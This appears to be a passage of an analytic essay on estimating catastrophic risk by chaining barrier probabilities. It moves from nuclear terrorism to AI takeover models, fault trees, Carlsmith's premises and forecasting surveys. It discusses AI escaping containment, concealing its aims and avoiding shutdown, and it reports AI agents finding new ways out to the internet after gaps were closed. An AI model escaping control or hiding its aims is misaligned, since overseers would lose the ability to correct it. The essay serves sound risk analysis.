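Both calculations are correct, apart from a misprint in one line of Bunn's, which gives the chance that a state would supply the material as 0.5 instead of 0.05. His result uses the right figure.

Most of the difference comes from how many steps each man divides the job into. If a group had Mueller's even odds at each of Bunn's three stages, its overall chance of success would be 12.5 per cent. At one chance in three per stage, it would still be nearly 4 per cent. A group facing 20 tasks would need an 87 per cent chance at each to match Bunn's 5.6 per cent.

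Whether 50 or 87 per cent is more accurate depends on how big each task is, and tasks have no natural size. Mueller says he could have split some of his entries into two or three. If he had split five of them into three parts each and kept even odds throughout, he would have had 30 tasks and a one-in-a-billion chance of success, although nothing about the terrorists had changed. If a task with even odds consists of three parts, the chance of success at each part has to be about 79 per cent.

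He would answer that most of the tasks are so hard that a 50% chance of success at each one overstates the terrorists' odds, however he divides the tasks. That may be true, but he has no success rates for any of them, and he calls the exercise tentative.

Bunn's inputs are guesses too, though he tries to tie some of them to history. He counts three to six known attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material over 15 years, which suggests that each group has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year. He uses 30 per cent to allow for undetected attempts. At 15 per cent, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to about 16 per cent. He calculates that halving the chances of obtaining the material and of building the bomb would bring it down to 8 per cent. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, called his calculation plausible but, as he concedes, not definitive.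 Bunn invites readers who dislike his numbers to put in their own.

No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb in the twenty years since. At Bunn's estimate of 3.4 per cent a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about 50 per cent, while on Mueller's figures it is almost 100 per cent. The record therefore favours Mueller's estimate over Bunn's by only about two to one.

### Are such numbers worth having?

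In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) think that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", meaning that no analyst knows enough to give it a meaningful probability. They point out that estimates of the yearly risk differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. Unlike insurers, who can count car crashes, analysts have no record of nuclear terrorist attacks to count, and related events provide too little evidence to make up for this.

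The quoted range is wide partly because its two ends use different units. The low figure is Mueller's probability for a single attempt, while the high figure, from the political scientist Graham Allison, is a forecast for a decade. The two would still be far apart if converted to the same units, so the main complaint stands.

Downes and Hobbs have a second objection, which matters more for AI. Terrorists adapt, so multiplying fixed probabilities fits them less well than it fits a machine, whose parts fail at rates engineers can measure. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other hostage-taking and assassinations rose and killed about as many people. An analyst also has to enter the probability that a group will choose a given route, which is much of what the model should calculate.

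They would still keep the models to find out what people disagree about. Comparing Mueller and Bunn, for example, narrows a quarrel about whether to worry to the question of how many separate chances a group has to fail.

### One AI in ten

Multiplication does not require the barriers to be independent. It requires each probability to take account of the earlier successes:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*)

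The second term is the chance that an attacker who has already passed barrier *A* will also pass barrier *B*. Analysts make a mistake when they use the chance for an average attacker instead.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that five barriers stand between an AI and a catastrophe, and that AIs on average pass each one with probability 0.3. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing all five is

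0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024

or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that the AIs differ. One in ten is so capable that it passes each barrier with probability 0.9, and the other nine pass each with probability 0.233. The average is still 0.3 at every barrier, but the chance that a randomly chosen AI passes all five is

0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 0.06

or 6 per cent, about 25 times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the capable tenth. Somebody who tested each barrier separately would be right about every barrier and badly wrong about the whole.

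An AI that has passed one barrier is more likely to be a capable one, so each barrier it passes raises the estimated chance that it will pass the next.

| Barrier | Chance of passing it, for an AI that has passed all the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| First | 30 per cent |
| Second | 43 per cent |
| Third | 65 per cent |
| Fourth | 81 per cent |
| Fifth | 87 per cent |

High capability is a common cause here because it weakens several barriers at once. Mueller argues that his 20 tasks are effectively independent, but to be safe he supposes that links between them might raise the odds of success a thousandfold, from one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. That increase could be far too small. If one group in a hundred had a 90 per cent chance at each task, and every other group were certain to fail, a group picked at random would have about a one in 820 chance of completing all 20. Such a capable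 group may not exist. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but never came close to a bomb, which is some evidence that a group of that kind would be very rare.

A well-known political forecast went wrong in much this way. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. His win does not prove that 2 per cent was too low, but success at each stage depended on his popularity with Republican voters, so surviving the early stages was good evidence that he would survive the later ones. Silver later criticised his own forecast.

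### A hundred attempts

Even a small chance adds up if enough attackers try. With five independent barriers at 0.3, a hundred independent attempts give a chance of at least one success of

1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

An article from NDU Press (2018) uses the same reasoning to explain why the investor Warren Buffett would not let his companies insure against nuclear terrorism. If the risk stays at 10 per cent a year for 50 years, an attack is almost certain.

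The answer depends heavily on the condition "and stays there". Repeated attempts can share a cause, just as barriers can, but this shifts the answer in the opposite direction. In the example with one capable AI in ten, the result depends on which AIs make the hundred attempts.

| | One attempt | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All AIs alike, barriers independent | 0.24 per cent | 22 per cent |
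| One AI in ten very capable, a different AI each time | 6 per cent | 99.8 per cent |
| One AI in ten very capable, all attempts by copies of one AI | 6 per cent | 16 per cent |

In the last row, the copies are either all capable or all mediocre. Nine times in ten they are mediocre, and then even a series of a hundred attempts has only about a 7 per cent chance of success. So a common cause makes a single attempt much more dangerous, but it can make a long series less dangerous than if the attempts were independent.

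The real situation is somewhere between the last two rows, because a few companies run enormous numbers of copies but release new models several times a year. Each new model is another draw, so a hundred failures by one model are reassuring only about that model.

The odds also change with repeated attempts. Mueller expects them to worsen for the attackers, because every failed plot exposes a weakness that defenders can fix. But attackers also learn. After OpenAI closed the gaps that its agents had used to reach the internet in July 2026, the agents found another way out within days.

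The security scholar Michael Levi, whom Mueller cites, calculates that a terrorist with an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each of ten barriers has only about a 10 per cent chance of overcoming them all. He thinks those odds might deter the terrorist from trying. An AI that would lose little by failing would have less reason to be deterred than a terrorist, who may lose his life.

### Fault trees

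Engineers have a way to draw all this. A fault tree puts the disaster at the top and branches downwards into the events that could cause it. Where an AND gate joins two events, both must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, using conditional ones if they are linked. Where an OR gate joins them, either is enough. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

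The method became prominent in nuclear power, and so did its main weakness, which is that one event can disable several safeguards at once. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to check for air leaks. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back one another up. Losing them all should have required several separate failures, but one fire was enough because their cables ran close together. The operators found another way to cool the reactor.

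Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision*, drew a fault tree for AI. It covers one kind of danger, an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Under the top event are six conditions, and all of them must hold:

- such self-improvement is possible
- somebody builds an AI that can do it
- containment fails
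- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it from causing harm

They assign no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. The tree is useful for showing which condition a precaution would affect. For example, review boards for risky research could reduce the chance of the second condition, and work on safe goals could reduce the chance of the fourth.

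Barrett and Baum's tree includes hardly any of the practical barriers. It assumes that an AI whose containment fails gains enough power for "complete world domination", a phrase they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The precautions they model under containment include limits built into the AI, improvements to human abilities, and other AIs that keep it in check. They expressly leave out containment measures that the rest of society might take. Those would include guards, inspectors and suspicious neighbours, so the tree can't show how much protection they give.

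Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to give a probability. They warn against multiplying capability, autonomy, access and so on in one formula for every danger, because different routes need different things. Misuse by a person, for example, may require almost no autonomy from the AI, so a formula that multiplied by autonomy would give a risk near zero even if nothing else prevented the misuse.

In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (*Risk Analysis*, 2024), Baum later took a more direct approach, comparing the abilities that earlier theorists thought an AI would need to take over the world with those of language models. He concluded that the models of the time fell well short and that later ones might too, but that experts disagreed enough to leave some risk. He advised governments to watch for changes and be ready to do more if warning signs appeared.

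His verdict applied to models of GPT-4's generation and is now out of date. Theorists had long listed hacking and persuasion among the abilities an AI would need. By 2026, models had taken over a simulated corporate network from start to finish and had changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. These look like the kind of warning signs he had in mind. The method is still useful, because anyone can repeat the comparison with new models to see which barrier is weakening.

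### Six premises, one of them about barriers

The best-known calculation of the risk from AI is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It breaks the risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so he doesn't need them to be independent.

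| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes and carries out strategic plans | 65 per cent |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80 per cent |
| It is much harder to build such AI that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40 per cent |
| Some of this AI seeks power and causes more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 per cent |
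| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 per cent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 per cent |

The product is about 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's fifth premise, which he puts at 40 per cent, covers nearly everything that could stop a hostile AI in the physical world. If strong barriers lowered that estimate to 10 per cent and the others stayed the same, the total probability would fall to about 1.3 per cent. If weak barriers raised it to 90 per cent, the total would be nearly 12 per cent. This one estimate, for which Carlsmith has no data, can therefore change the total by a factor of nine.

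The common cause matters most for the fifth premise. By that stage the AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, even though people wanted to stop it. An AI that could do that is probably not an average one, so its chance of getting further should be higher than it would have looked at the outset. But the damage would also alarm everyone, and governments that had ignored the danger would start to act.

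Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought that most of Carlsmith's numbers were much too low. He argued that dividing a danger into stages tends to understate it, because people are reluctant to give any stage the very high probability it may deserve. The worked example partly supports him, since the later conditional probabilities rise steeply. But the solution is to estimate those probabilities properly, because a forecaster who refuses to divide the danger at all can hide many weak steps in the argument.

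Carlsmith's 5 per cent is his estimate of the chance that people lose all power. They might survive that, so it isn't an estimate of extinction either, and he and RAND were addressing different questions.

### Many routes to the same end

A chain of premises can also understate the danger by describing only one route to catastrophe, because blocking that route leaves others open. Kaj Sotala makes this argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). An AI might become powerful suddenly or gradually, alone or together with other systems. It might escape, or its owners might release it because a competitor had already done so.

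Sotala also thinks an AI might need much less power than the usual scenarios assume to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as at least ten million deaths. Those scenarios, including Barrett and Baum's, require enough power to dominate the world. An AI could do that much harm and still lose in the end. It might even attack knowing it could lose, if it thought waiting was worse.

In a fault tree, his routes hang from an OR gate. Ten independent routes with a 2 per cent chance each give

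1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent. The catch is again independence. If all ten routes need the same thing, such as an AI that conceals its aims from its makers for years, they may open and close together, and the total may be barely above 2 per cent. Counting routes is also as arbitrary as counting tasks. Splitting a task into more steps pushes the estimate down, and splitting a route into more variants pushes it up. Someone determined to reach a given answer can do it either way.

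People tend to underestimate the probability of routes that are left off a list. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed one group a full fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and another group the same tree with several main branches removed. Judging by the first group's answers, the second group should have assigned about 47 per cent to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14 per cent.

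Readers of any short list of AI scenarios will probably also give too little weight to what is missing. They may underestimate the risk because they forget routes that aren't on the list, or overestimate it because a vivid story about one route makes them forget obstacles it leaves out.

### What forecasters say

Carlsmith estimates the barriers separately, but most published figures for AI risk are overall judgements, in which people weigh everything at once and name a number. The largest effort to collect such judgements carefully was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events over months or a few years. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them.

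The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts' figures come from specialists in each danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
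| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55 per cent | 0.07 per cent |
| Catastrophe caused by an engineered disease | 3 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| Extinction caused by an engineered disease | 1 per cent | 0.01 per cent |

The experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, barely narrowed the gap.

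The forecasts give indirect evidence about barriers, though the survey did not ask about them. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe estimates how often forecasters expect a catastrophe to end in extinction. For nuclear weapons, the result is about 7 per cent among the experts and 2 per cent among the superforecasters, which fits RAND's view that a nuclear war would leave survivors. For AI, it is 25 and 18 per cent. Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, seem to think that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would have a fair chance of killing the rest. These percentages are only approximate because they are calculated from the medians of separate questions.

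Neither specialists nor superforecasters are obviously more trustworthy. People who specialize in a danger tend to have worried about it beforehand. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

The institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025. The two groups had been about equally accurate, but both had underestimated progress in AI. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI models reached that standard in July 2025. These errors are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk somewhat, though participants who did better on the short-term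 questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Forecasters can also underestimate AI's progress in mathematics without underestimating how hard it is to kill people.

In a smaller study the institute published in 2024, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks examining why they disagreed. Their views hardly changed, and they finished with median estimates of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent respectively for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The most informative question they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The sceptics' doubts were more about how soon the danger would come than whether it was real. Over a thousand years, they put the chance of a very bad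 outcome from AI at 30 per cent, which was much closer to the worried group's estimate.

Overall judgements can also break the rules of probability without anyone noticing. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and divided some questions among random groups. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and its median answer was 5 per cent. Another was asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10 per cent. The second outcome is one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely, but naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

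### Estimating what a barrier is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to estimating the effect of individual barriers in a 2025 study of biological risk. It asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how various circumstances would change it. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

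Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but testing that accompanied the study found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it in April 2025. The condition was a test score, and Hong's trial later showed that such scores revealed little about how beginners perform at a laboratory bench, so o3's result does not establish that the risk had risen fivefold. The experts may have assumed that the test measured the barrier that mattered.

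They also expected that mandatory screening of orders for genetic material, combined with stronger safeguards on AI models, would cut the risk from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent a year, removing more than nine-tenths of the increase. These estimates are judgements, and no one has measured the effect of either precaution. But a government can use them more easily than a single probability of the end of the world, because they are about measures it could adopt.
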